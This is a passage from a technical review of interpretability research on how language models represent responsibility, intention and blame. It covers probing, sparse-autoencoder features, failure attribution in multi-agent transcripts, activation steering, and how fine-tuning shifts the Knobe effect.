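Griffiths and Musolesi also switched off neurons that were active mainly for agents. This hurt performance in small models but improved it in larger ones. Neither study tested a current large model, and Griffiths and Musolesi's largest had only about 57 million parameters outside its word vectors. If the effect of switching off these neurons can reverse among models this small, findings about them may not carry over to models a thousand times larger.

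### Probing for the five dimensions

The most direct evidence on responsibility comes from Yu and colleagues, who trained probes for the five attribution dimensions on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B.

1. The model reads a story and a question about one person's responsibility or blame, reasons in writing, and answers "high", "medium", "low" or "no".
2. The researchers find the point at which the model is about to produce that answer and record the activations there at every layer.
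3. For each dimension and layer, they train a logistic probe to predict whether the dimension is present for the person in the question. The correct labels come from the story templates or, for the Reddit disputes, from the two experts.
4. They test the probe on stories that it did not learn from.

The vignettes cover eight types of event. The researchers trained each probe on seven types and tested it on the eighth, so a probe tested on artillery strikes had no artillery strikes in its training data. The Reddit stories have no such types, so the researchers divided them at random into ten parts and tested on each part in turn. They trained separate probes for English and Chinese so that no probe was trained on a translation of a story used to test it.

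They report balanced accuracy, which matters here because intention, for example, is present in 71% of the questions.

The table shows the results for each dimension. It also shows whether a person's role in the vignette already determines that dimension, because this affects how to read the results.

| Dimension | How well probes recovered it | Does it vary within a role in the vignettes? |
|---|---|---|
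| Intention | Close to 90% in Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen3 models | Yes, except in chains of command |
| Obligation | Close to 90% in the same three models | No |
| Foreknowledge | Less well, especially in the two smallest models | Yes |
| Voluntariness | Differs between models | No |
| Controllability | Differs between models | Only in stories with a supervisor or chain of command |

The figures near 90% come from the best layers and dimensions. Balanced accuracy averaged 71.1% across all models, dimensions and layers. Accuracy generally rose from the early to the middle layers and stayed high, often peaking before the final layer. The pattern was similar for questions about responsibility and questions about blame.

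Even in Llama 3.2 1B, whose answers ranked the people in a story almost at random, the probes scored above chance in most of the middle and later layers. Either the model has information about the dimensions but fails to use it, or the probes detect something too general to help with ranking, such as whether anyone in the story acted on purpose.

### What the controls rule out

Yu and colleagues compared the probes with three controls, each of which addresses a different doubt.

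In the first comparison, probes trained on shuffled labels scored close to 50% in all five models, as expected if the training procedure is sound.

They also compressed each vector to 64 numbers, each a random mixture of the original ones. Probes generally did better with the full vectors, which mainly shows that the compression loses some of the information they use. The comparison is less informative about what that information is, because a random mixture can preserve much of the original information.

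The remaining control tests whether the labels can be predicted from wording alone. It represents each story by how often each string of three to five characters appears, giving more weight to strings that are rare across stories. Probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and the two Qwen3 models beat this control at most layers. Probes on the two smaller models did not beat it consistently, so wording could account for much of what those probes found.

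The wording control uses only the text of the story, not the question, so its input is the same for every person in the story. In the artillery example, it has to give the general, the platoon leader and the soldier the same label for foreknowledge, and at least one of these labels will be wrong. Activations recorded after the question can reflect which person the question names, so a probe could beat the control by combining simple word patterns with that person's name or rank. A stricter control would also use the question and the model's written reasoning.

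### Written reasoning before the answer

The model may have already written a sentence such as "the general did not know about the workers" before the probe reads the activations. The probe might then only be detecting a conclusion the model has already written. The activations would still contain that information, but we would learn little about how the model reached its conclusion, and a supervisor could get the same information by reading the text.

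Yu and colleagues also trained new probes at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Balanced accuracy averaged 73.8%, slightly higher than the 71.1% at the answer, and four of the five models had higher averages at the earlier point. The prompts included instructions to analyze step by step but did not name the five dimensions, so this information was available in the activations without being requested.

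Written reasoning therefore can't explain the overall result. It may explain part of the result for Qwen3-8B, the one exception, whose activations gave better scores for voluntariness, foreknowledge and controllability after the reasoning. The model might have computed these properties while generating the reasoning, or the probe might have detected them from the finished text. A probe trained on only the words of the reasoning would help to distinguish these explanations.

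The early result also doesn't show that the model had finished judging by the end of the prompt, because many of the stories state the relevant facts outright. The artillery example, for instance, states who knew about the workers. Carrying that fact forward to the end of the prompt is useful, but it is a smaller step than inferring what someone ought to have foreseen.

### Duty or rank

A more serious rival explanation for the high obligation score is that a probe could do well by detecting who is in charge, even if the model doesn't represent duty at all. In all 472 vignettes, a person's role determines whether that person has a duty to prevent harm. In stories about a supervisor and an intern, for example, the duty always belongs to the supervisor.

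Testing on unseen types of event does not remove this problem, because the same relationships recur in different settings. When the artillery stories are in the test set, the training set still includes stories in which a superior orders a gunman to open fire. A probe that learned from those stories that superiors have the duty would classify the general correctly for the wrong reason. The company stories include all three kinds of relationship, but when the researchers held them out together, other examples of supervision and command remained in the training set.

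A person's role also determines voluntariness in every vignette, yet in some models the probes recovered voluntariness less reliably than obligation. A quantity can therefore be determined by role and still not score highly. Rank may be easier to detect than the kind of pressure that makes an act involuntary.

This problem affects the Reddit stories less, since the experts judged each person's duty individually and everyday disputes involve less standardised roles. But the published curves combine both sets of stories, so they don't show whether obligation remains easy to decode in the Reddit stories alone. It would help to test on a kind of relationship left out of training, for example by training on stories without a chain of command and testing on those with one. It would also help to write stories in which the higher-ranking person isn't the one with the duty, such as one where a senior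 officer is visiting as a guest and a junior officer is in charge of safety.

Intention is the better supported of the two high scores, because it varies within roles in 400 of the 472 vignettes. Foreknowledge provides the cleanest comparison, since it varies in every kind of story and is present in about half of the questions. It is the dimension that probes could least easily infer from rank, and it is among those they recovered less well. They did better on obligation, which they could most easily infer from rank.

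Yu and colleagues caution against extending the results beyond the five models and the prompts they tested.

### Attaching a property to the right agent

Even a perfect foreknowledge signal is of little use if the model can't keep track of whose knowledge it is. Researchers call this the binding problem, and a small example shows why it arises. Let the vectors g and p stand for the general and the platoon leader, and a and u for "aware" and "unaware". If a model simply added up everything in the story, it would get

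g + p + a + u

whichever of the two men was aware of the workers. The sum contains both people and both properties, but not which belongs to whom.

Tensor product binding, an older idea from neural network research, solves this by multiplying each property by its owner before adding:

g ⊗ u + p ⊗ a

Here ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a grid. If the general is aware and the platoon leader is not, the total changes to g ⊗ a + p ⊗ u. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) applies a related idea, in which a "filler" such as a person occupies a "role", to language models.

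A language model could also track which property belongs to which person without multiplication, because each token has its own vector. It could store "unaware" in the vector for "general" and "aware" in the vector for "platoon leader", and attention could retrieve the right property when a question mentions one of them. BERT has an attention head for thematic roles, which shows that a head can link words according to who acted, but not that heads keep track of knowledge or duty.

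The probes for the five dimensions can't distinguish these possibilities because they read a single token after the question has picked out a person, and by then the model may have already retrieved the information about that person. To find out how the model stores the information, researchers would have to probe the tokens that name each person, then swap the names in the story and see whether the labels move with the names.

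The existing data could support a simpler test, which is to count how often the probe gets both people right when two people in a story have different labels. The published scores pool all people and stories, so they don't show this directly. But when two people differ in obligation, a signal that is the same for both must be wrong about one of them. A score near 90% therefore suggests that the activations distinguish people within a story, even if only by rank.

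### Features labelled as blame or apology

Sparse autoencoders find features without a researcher choosing the concept first, and some of these features have labels that mention blame or responsibility. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of sparse autoencoder features, includes examples from GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. Language models wrote the labels by looking for a common theme in the text that activates each feature.

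GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled one feature from layer 7 of GPT-2 small "countries or entities responsible for actions or events", while GPT-4o mini labeled the same feature as words and phrases that indicate responsibility or blame in a context of conflict. The first label implies that the feature identifies the responsible agent, whereas the second implies only that it identifies responsibility or blame as a topic.

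The catalogue also lists the words that this feature directly makes more likely as the next token. They include "responsible", "blame" and "culprit", but also "contributing" and "influencing", which apply equally well to rainfall or interest rates. The feature is active on about one token in a hundred, which also suggests that it covers more than accusations. It might represent causal explanation in general.

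Another GPT-2 feature, from layer 6, has the label "statements indicating blame or responsibility" on Neuronpedia. The token it promotes most is "lessly", and it also promotes "forgiven", "fault", "less" and "line". Because "lessly", "less" and "line" can complete "faultlessly", "blameless" and "fault line", the feature may respond partly to the word "fault" itself, including in a passage about earthquakes.

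For Llama 3.1 8B, Neuronpedia has a feature labelled "Apologies and responsibility". Two other language models also described it in terms of apologising and accepting responsibility, so the labels agree better here. The tokens listed as promoted by the feature, such as "CNN" and "%d", have no obvious connection with apologies or responsibility. The list therefore provides no independent support for the label, but it doesn't show that the label is wrong, because it ignores the effect of the later layers and the feature comes from well before the end of the model.

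People say "I'm sorry for your loss" without having caused the loss, and a company may accept responsibility without apologising. Researchers could test whether the feature tracks apology or fault by comparing its activity on sentences that express only one of them. Pairs such as "Anna blamed Ben" and "Ben blamed Anna" would show whether it also passes the agent test.

### Finding the step at fault in a failed task

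Some researchers have tried to locate fault in transcripts of multi-agent systems, in which several language models share a task. One model might plan, for example, while others search the web or write code. When the task fails, engineers want to know which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. The model under study reads the transcript but is not one of the agents.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the root cause of a failure as the earliest decisive error. A step is a decisive error if the system succeeds when that step is replaced with a correct action, everything before it is left unchanged, and the rest of the task is run again. This is close to the familiar test of whether the outcome would have happened without the act. The label therefore covers only the causal part of responsibility, not what the agent knew, intended or had a duty to do.

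In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. They recorded the models' activations at the end of every step in a transcript and trained a linear probe to separate the mistaken step from the rest. The probe's prediction for a new transcript is the step with the highest score.

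For transcripts averaging 9 steps, the probes found the right step in 36.5% to 47.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 11.1% to 23.8% for the best of three ways of prompting the same models. For transcripts averaging 29 steps, the probes scored 17.9% to 28.6% and the best prompts 3.6% to 17.9%. The probes found the right step more often than the prompts did for every model and both kinds of transcript. They also usually did better at identifying the right agent, which is easier because picking any step by that agent counts as correct.

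Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode the location of the mistake but fail to express it. The comparison favours the probes, however, because they were trained on labelled transcripts and the prompted models were not. The probes may also have learned where mistakes usually occur or which agents usually make them. A classifier using only each step's position and its agent's role would test this, but the study doesn't include one.

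The scores are also uncertain. The percentages imply about 63 short and 28 long test transcripts, so one long transcript changes a score by 3.6 percentage points. The researchers trained probes at two places in every layer and do not explain how they chose which result to report. If they chose the best score on the test transcripts, luck would have raised it.

Much stronger models can often identify the right step when asked. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 52.4% of short transcripts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39.3% of long ones, both higher than any probe on the small models. The gap between activations and answers may therefore be smaller in stronger models, but the study did not examine their activations.

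Zheng and colleagues also identified attention heads that tend to focus on the mistaken step when a model is about to answer. They picked a step by a vote across a few of these heads, then fed it into the heads that write the answer. In all seven models, this found the mistaken step more accurately than the best prompt did, for both short and long transcripts. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on short transcripts rose from 23.8% to 38.1%. As with thematic roles in BERT, attention heads carried information that had little effect on the model's usual output.

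Jin and colleagues found that, in the final layer of the model they examined, the activations for the root cause closely resembled those for other steps in the same run. This is compatible with the probe results, because similarity depends on everything a vector contains, including the topic and format of a step, whereas a probe can use one informative direction and ignore the rest. The probes also had access to every layer. When Jin and colleagues selected layers and trained a further network on those layers' activations, they identified the root cause more often than the existing methods they tested.

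The step with the clearest signs of failure may not be the one that caused it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page, and is followed by failed attempts to recover. A detector that looks for signs of failure may pick one of those attempts and attribute the failure to an agent that was dealing with an earlier mistake.

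Their method gives each step an error score from its activations, then uses attention to estimate how much each later step depends on each earlier one. It passes some of the later steps' error scores back to the steps they depend on. On the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues used, the method with Qwen3.5-9B found the decisive step in 47.6% of the shorter transcripts and 34.5% of the longer ones, compared with 39.7% and 21.8% for the strongest competing method with the same model. The method needs no step labels to compute its scores, although the researchers used some to choose its settings.

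Attention weights show which earlier text a model draws on, but they are only a rough guide to what caused what. A later step may refer repeatedly to a correct instruction and barely mention the faulty one. Still, the improvement suggests that a useful signal of fault has to include how steps depend on one another as well as how bad each one looks.

All of these methods assume that each failed run has one correct culprit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues instead that a task can have several valid routes to success and that experts may reasonably blame different steps. Suppose a planner gives a vague instruction and a programmer misreads it. Either a clearer instruction or a request for clarification would have prevented the failure. If the label names only the planner, a probe that picks the programmer counts as wrong, even though many engineers would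 agree with it.

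## Editing activations to change judgments about other agents

Steering can test whether a model's ratings depend on the information that probes find in its activations. Yu and colleagues steered the five small models they had probed, along each of the five attribution dimensions. Tak and colleagues did something similar for emotions, changing how strongly a model represented an event as someone else's doing.

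### Isolating one dimension

Because the attribution dimensions overlap in stories, the weights of a probe for foreknowledge may point partly towards obligation or controllability, and steering along them would change several things at once. To reduce this problem, Yu and colleagues remove whatever part of the weights a mixture of the other probes could reproduce:

v̂ = w − W(WᵀW + γI)⁻¹Wᵀw

v = v̂ / ‖v̂‖

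The vector w contains the weights of the probe for the target dimension, and each column of W contains the weights of one of the other probes. The expression after the minus sign is the combination of the other probes' weights that is closest to w. The term γI, a small positive number times the identity matrix, keeps the calculation stable when some of those probes are nearly identical. The second line divides the remainder by its length so that pushes along different dimensions have the same size.

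Suppose activations had only three numbers. The foreknowledge probe has weights (1, 1, 0), and the only other probe, for obligation, has weights (0, 1, 0). With γ = 0, the formula subtracts (0, 1, 0) from the foreknowledge weights and leaves (1, 0, 0). Adding this vector raises the foreknowledge score by 1 and leaves the obligation score unchanged. Adding a vector of the same length along the original foreknowledge weights would raise the obligation score by 0.71. With γ = 0.25, the formula subtracts only 0.8 of the obligation weights, so adding the remainder, (1, 0.2, 0), still raises the obligation score by 0.2.

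The subtraction works less well if every probe has picked up the same unwanted signal. If the third number represents general condemnation of the person, and the weights are (1, 0, 1) for foreknowledge and (0, 1, 1) for obligation, the remainder is (1, −0.5, 0.5). Adding it leaves the obligation score unchanged, but only because more condemnation offsets a fall in the second number. The remainder keeps half of the condemnation in the original foreknowledge weights. With four other probes built the same way, it would keep a fifth, so an edit could make the model's judgments harsher in general without changing any of the other probes' scores.

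Scaling can also magnify noise. If the other probes can reproduce nearly all of the target's weights, the small remainder may be mostly noise, and scaling it to length 1 makes that noise larger. Yu and colleagues skip a direction when almost nothing is left of it.

### What counts as a successful edit

In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues let the model reason in writing and then edit its activations once, at one layer, just before it gives its answer:

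new activation = old activation + η × α × v

The sign η is +1 to strengthen the dimension and −1 to weaken it, and α, the size of the edit, is 8. The model then produces a single token, and the researchers take whichever of "no", "low", "medium" and "high" scores highest as its rating. Every story ends badly, so attribution theory predicts that strengthening any of the five dimensions will tend to raise the rating and weakening it will tend to lower it.

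The researchers push "low" and "medium" answers both up and down. They push "no" answers only up and "high" answers only down, because those are the ends of the scale. An answer counts as a success only if every push moves it in the direction the theory predicts. For example, if the model first rates the soldier's blame as "medium", the upward push has to produce "high" and the downward push has to produce "low" or "no".

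The researchers also require the edit to outperform two other edits of the same size, one along a random direction and one along a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. If an edit along the foreknowledge direction changes the model's answer from "low" to "medium" but a random edit does too, the foreknowledge edit fails that comparison.

For each combination of model, task, layer and dimension, the researchers then test whether more than half of all answers succeed. The p-value is the probability of getting at least as many successes as they observed if each answer had a 50% chance of succeeding. It must be below 0.01 in each of the comparisons with the unedited answer, the random push and the shuffled-label push. This requires at least 63 successes with 100 questions, but only about 52% with 3,800, roughly the number the benchmark has for each task.

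An edit can fail this demanding test and still have an effect. An edit that moved 45% of answers in the predicted direction, and none in the opposite direction, would fail. Answers in the middle of the scale are especially hard to count as successes because both pushes must work. If each push worked 70% of the time, independently of the other, both would work for only 49% of "low" and "medium" answers. The test is therefore easier for a model that mostly answers "no" or "high", so it is risky to compare models by how many tests they pass.

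The p-values are also somewhat too low because the calculation treats every question as independent, even though the same vignette supplies questions about two or three people in two languages. This matters most for results only slightly above one half.

### Which dimensions changed the ratings

Yu and colleagues edited each model at five depths: 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through its layers, and the final layer. Five models, five dimensions and two tasks made 50 settings at each depth. At 60% depth, 33 of the 50 passed, compared with 6 at 20% and 9 at the final layer.

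| Dimension | Where edits passed |
|---|---|
| Intention | All five models, for both responsibility and blame, at 60% and 80% depth |
| Obligation | The same |
| Voluntariness | All five models, but only at some of the middle layers |
| Foreknowledge | Both tasks in the two Llama models, responsibility only in the two Qwen models |
| Controllability | A few isolated layers, the fewest of any dimension |

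At 60% depth, intention and obligation account for 20 of the 33 passes, and the other three dimensions account for 13 out of a possible 30. Intention and obligation, which have the most reliable influence, are also the dimensions that probes recovered best. This may reflect how the models work or it may come from the method, because a less accurate probe gives a less accurate direction to push in.

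Any ambiguity in what a probe detects also affects edits based on that probe. If the obligation probe partly detects rank, an edit along its direction may raise a person's rating by making the model treat that person as being in charge. The intention result is less vulnerable to this problem.

In the Qwen models, foreknowledge edits passed the test for responsibility but not for blame. This is surprising because ignorance is a standard excuse, and the experts' instructions mention it as a reason to lower blame even when someone remains responsible. If anything, foreknowledge should affect blame more than responsibility. The strictness of the test could explain the result, since the edits might have changed many blame ratings but fewer than half of them.

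Edits also passed in the two models that could barely do the task. In DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, edits to voluntariness passed for both responsibility and blame at 60% and 80% depth, although the unedited model ranked the people in a story almost at random. Edits to intention and obligation passed in Llama 3.2 1B, whose own rankings were no better. Editing a dimension can therefore change a model's ratings even if the model makes little sensible use of that dimension on its own.

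One explanation is that these models connect the dimension to the answer correctly but represent it too weakly to affect most ratings. Another is that the edit produces a state that never occurs in normal use. Researchers could distinguish these cases by measuring the usual distance along v between the model's activations for people with and without the property, then pushing by that distance. If the usual distance were 1, we would learn little about the model's ordinary behaviour from a push of 8.

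### Stronger pushes and earlier pushes

Yu and colleagues repeated the edits with α set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. They scored the four answers from 0 to 3 and calculated the average change in the predicted direction, counting unchanged answers as zero. For both tasks, this average generally rose as α increased. Between α = 1 and α = 16, it rose most in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-4B.

This average can be large even when the success rate on the pass-or-fail test is low. If a model answers "high" to 100 questions and weakening a dimension turns 30 of those answers into "no", the average change is 0.9 of a level, but the success rate is only 30%. The average also compares edited answers only with unedited ones, so it does not show whether a random edit of the same size would have had as large an effect.

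The same α can disturb one model much more than another, depending on how large their activations are. Adding a vector of length 8 changes an activation vector of length 20 by 40%, but one of length 200 by 4%. The greater response of Llama 3.2 1B therefore does not show that small models have simpler representations of responsibility.

In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues edited the activations after the model had written its reasoning, so the edit couldn't change text saying, for example, that the general had no way of knowing about the workers. To test an earlier edit, they trained new probes at the last token of the prompt, edited the activations there, and let the model write its reasoning and answer as usual. Some edits at middle layers still passed, mainly in the Llama models, but the results were uneven across models and dimensions.

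This contrasts with the decoding results, in which probes did slightly better at the end of the prompt than just before the answer. A plausible explanation is that an early edit changes only one layer at one token and leaves the story the same. As the model writes, it can keep drawing on the sentence that states who knew about the workers, and each new sentence of reasoning may restore the original fact. The early edits that survived are still more informative than those made just before the answer, because their effect had to last through all of the model's reasoning. Comparing the reasoning with and without the edit would add to this evidence. If strengthening the foreknowledge direction led the model to write that the general must have known, there would be much better reason to think the direction represents knowledge.

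### Agency, anger and guilt

Tak and colleagues had earlier applied the method of isolating one direction from the others to emotions. They used crowd-enVENT, a dataset of 6,800 short accounts in which people described a time they felt a particular emotion. The writers also rated the event on 23 appraisals, which are judgments such as how pleasant or sudden it was and whether they or someone else caused it. One writer, who felt proud of baking a strawberry cobbler, rated other-agency (the degree to which someone else caused the event) 1 out of 5, while another, frightened by a housemate with a knife, rated it 5.

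The models had to name the writer's emotion from a list of 13. Their answers matched the writer's reported emotion about 40% of the time or more, compared with about 50% for human readers and 7% for guessing. After Tak and colleagues excluded the misclassified accounts, at least 2,700 remained per model.

For each appraisal they studied in Llama 3.2 1B, they then trained a regression probe to predict the writer's rating from the activations at the last token. Like the emotion probes, these stopped improving at about layer 10. The researchers removed the overlap between the directions as described above (without the stabilising γ) and added or subtracted the result at each layer in turn.

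At layer 9, raising other-agency made the model answer "anger" more often, and lowering it made the model answer "guilt" more often. Both emotions are unpleasant, but appraisal theory distinguishes them by whether the fault lies with someone else or with oneself. The edit therefore did more than make the model's answers more negative. Tak and colleagues report detailed results for edits to other-agency, pleasantness and predictability, but not for self-agency.

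Combining two edits gives a stronger test. The researchers pushed pleasantness and other-agency at the same time, in all four combinations:

| Pleasantness | Other-agency | Answers that became more common |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | Raised | Joy |
| Raised | Lowered | Pride, with no answers of joy |
| Lowered | Raised | Anger |
| Lowered | Lowered | Guilt and fear, with no answers of anger |

The same change in pleasantness led to different emotions depending on who the model represented as responsible for the event. A single direction for good or bad feeling could not produce this pattern.

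The effect depended on which layers the researchers edited. In the early layers, strongly raising pleasantness could make joy and pride less common, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In the last layers, edits did very little, possibly because the appraisal directions no longer lined up with the emotion directions. The researchers measured this alignment for each appraisal and emotion using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarities matched the psychological theory, but they were strongest in the early layers and fell almost to zero by the last one, where a push towards other-agency was no longer also a push towards anger.

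Layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B is also the layer that Yu and colleagues edited as 60% depth, where most of their tests passed. This overlap between two different tasks does not show that the model has a particular place for judging agency, because steering often works in the middle layers.

Tak and colleagues caution that appraisals may only correlate with emotions in the model, or that emotions may influence appraisals rather than the reverse. In the dataset used to find the directions, people who felt angry usually rated other-agency high. A probe could therefore predict other-agency partly by detecting anger, and adding its direction would then add anger. Removing the overlap with other appraisals does not help, because the method does not subtract emotion vectors. Training the other-agency probe only on accounts with the same emotion would be a better safeguard, because anger could not then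 predict the rating.

Agency and emotion may be harder to separate in models than in people. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) compared eight language models with 72 people who rated the same emotional situations on 17 appraisals. The models' ratings separated emotions from one another much more sharply than people's did. A model that treats anger as always involving someone else's fault will provide few examples of one without the other. However, *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) reports that Llama 3's ratings of the accountability of oneself and others did not differ significantly between emotions, and that o3, Gemma and Mistral models also performed poorly at matching emotions with these appraisals. These studies did not test the 1-billion-parameter model that Tak and colleagues edited, so they don't show how closely it ties agency to emotion.

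The accounts also involve a simpler distinction than the artillery story. They are in the first person, and the question is always about the writer, so "other" covers everyone else. An edit that shifts responsibility from other people to the writer does not show that an edit could shift it from a soldier to a general. The answer "guilt" refers to what the writer felt, so it isn't evidence that the model represents itself as guilty.

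### Evidence from larger models

Tak and colleagues edited appraisals only in Llama 3.2 1B, to save computing time, and no one seems to have published an attempt to repeat the agency edits in a larger model. The closest extension is a study of jealousy by Shou and Guan (2026), *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, which covers eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for two factors that psychologists link to jealousy: whether another person did better, and whether the activity matters to one's identity.

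The researchers found each direction by averaging the difference in activations between paired stories. In one pair, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show, and the next performer sounds like a professional in one story but forgets the words in the other. After removing the overlap between directions, the researchers edited the models' activations as the models rated jealousy from 1 to 5. Strengthening either factor raised the ratings, and weakening it lowered them. The effects were most stable in the middle and later layers.

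Shou and Guan also included a control that the responsibility experiments lack. They found a direction that distinguishes Tuesday from Thursday and shifted activations along it by the same amount, which had little effect on jealousy. This is a better comparison than a random vector because the models do represent the day of the week. But the directions for the two real factors each run from less to more, unlike the weekday direction, so they could still contain a general signal for "a lot" that raises any numerical rating.

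The size of a push is hard to compare across model families. Shou and Guan used a strength of 15 for the Llama and Qwen models but 3,000 for the Gemma models, whose activations have much larger values.

Steering along emotion concepts also works in at least one large commercial model. Sofroniew and colleagues, cited in Billa's *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they affect its behaviour. Together with the jealousy results, this means the method probably works at larger scales. No one has yet tested whether larger models have separate, steerable directions for intention or duty.

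### Influence on a one-word answer

Yu and colleagues showed that editing activations along certain directions can change a rating at the moment a model gives it. This doesn't establish how the model arrived at the rating, and the change has several possible explanations.

The simplest alternative explanation is that the edit makes the word "high" more likely. When a model is about to answer "high", its activations contain some trace of that answer. If people who act on purpose usually get high ratings, a probe for intention could pick up that trace, and adding the probe's direction would directly raise the probability of the word. Adding a random direction, or one from a probe trained on shuffled labels, would not do this, so these controls can't rule out the explanation.

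Billa provides some evidence for this explanation. In Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary probe could classify a concept with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering in the early layers had no effect. The model's output step normally turns the last layer's activations into a score for each word. Steering worked at layers where this step could already recover the right word from that layer's activations. For example, a push towards Paris at layer 22 of 26 led the model to place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", while a push at layer 13 had no effect. Across 24 pairs of concepts in each of five models, the output step's best accuracy on a concept correlated with how strongly steering affected the output, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. The tests mostly involved facts with one-word answers, so they resemble choosing a label such as "high" more than making a judgment about duty.

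However, only 9 of 50 settings passed in the final layer. If the attribution directions only promoted a word, they should work best there, because almost no computation remains between the edit and the answer. The later layers therefore probably use the information that an earlier edit adds. This argument has two weaknesses. Activations usually grow larger from layer to layer, so a push of 8 disturbs the last layer proportionately less. Llama 3.2 1B also kept several effects in its final layer, so direct promotion of the answer is harder to rule out in that model. Making the same edit on questions unrelated to fault would be a simple check. Training the probes only on questions to which the model gives the same answer would keep them from picking up the answer itself.

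An edit could also raise blame by making the model more hostile. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steered models towards anger and then had them rate people whose negligence or wrongdoing had caused harm, such as by drunk driving or a medical error. When the models reasoned before answering, anger tended to increase both blame and the punishment they recommended. Without that reasoning, the effect shrank, disappeared or reversed in some models. Anger is not one of the attribution dimensions, so a direction can shift blame as the theory predicts without representing what the agent knew, intended or had a duty to do. If the probes for intention and obligation have both learned to detect condemnation, subtracting one from the other removes only part of the condemnation signal.

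Attribution theory makes more specific predictions that would help separate these possibilities. Strengthening foreknowledge should increase the blame the model assigns to the general, who did not know about the workers, but should make little difference for the platoon leader, who already knew. An edit that only made the model harsher would increase blame for both, unless the platoon leader's rating was already at the top of the scale. Strengthening obligation should matter most when the harm was unintentional, since that is when people ask whether someone should have prevented it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions are general tendencies and that, under the theories, the importance of each factor can depend on the others. Their test combines all the answers, so a model that added the same amount of blame in every case could pass it.

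The edits also don't show that a model attaches each property to the right person. The researchers change the activations after the question has named someone, so the change affects whoever the question is about. A more direct experiment would add the foreknowledge direction to the activations at the tokens that name the general in the story, then ask about all three people. If the model stores what each person knew with that person's name, the general's rating should rise while the soldier's and the platoon leader's stay the same.

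## What fine-tuning changes in judgments of intention

Developers usually train a chat model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. Fine-tuning, also called post-training, then turns the base model into an assistant by training it to imitate example answers and often also to produce answers that people prefer. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can show which stage produced a particular habit of judgment. Researchers have made this comparison for a well-known asymmetry in how people judge intention.

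### Harmful and helpful side effects

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe published a story, reprinted in *Cold Side-Effect Effect*, about the chairman of a company. The chairman hears that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. He answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Most people say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. If the story is changed only so that the programme helps the environment, most people say he did not help it intentionally, according to *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios*. Psychologists call this asymmetry the Knobe effect. People are also much more willing to blame the chairman for the harm than to praise him for the help.

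In the chairman's case, the badness of the outcome seems to influence the judgment of intention, whereas theories of responsibility usually assume that people judge intention before they assign blame. The same problem arises with the platoon leader in the artillery story, who foresaw the injuries. The intention dimension that Yu and colleagues steered avoids this problem because it covers only whether he acted deliberately.

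Psychologists disagree about why people judge harmful side effects to be more intentional than helpful ones. Ngo, Kelly and colleagues (2015), in *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality*, argue that two mechanisms are involved. In their experiments, people who reacted more negatively to a harmful side effect rated it as more intentional. Emotion made no difference for helpful side effects, which people rated as less intentional when they thought such behaviour was rare. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* argues against a role for emotion. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Uttich and Lombrozo propose that the judgment depends on whether the agent broke a norm, moral or otherwise.

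The Knobe effect may not be an error. *Moral judgment as information processing* points out that people expect others to prevent harm, so indifference to harm reveals more about a person than indifference to a benefit does. When researchers changed the stories to make the two chairmen's attitudes more alike, people judged the harm and the help equally intentional. People also rarely chose "intentionally" when they could say the chairman acted "knowingly". The effect in a model could therefore reflect a reasonable inference about the chairman's attitude, and removing it might make the model's judgments worse.

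### Ratings before and after fine-tuning

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested for the effect in base and fine-tuned versions of six open models. It used 80 scenarios based on those of Ngo and colleagues, 40 with a harmful side effect and 40 with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally.

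Each model answered every scenario 283 times, to match the number of people in the earlier research. The researchers varied the randomness of the sampling slightly between runs. They measured the Knobe effect as a gap:

gap = average rating for harmful side effects − average rating for helpful side effects

| Model | Base: harmful | Base: helpful | Base: gap | Fine-tuned: harmful | Fine-tuned: helpful | Fine-tuned: gap |
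|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

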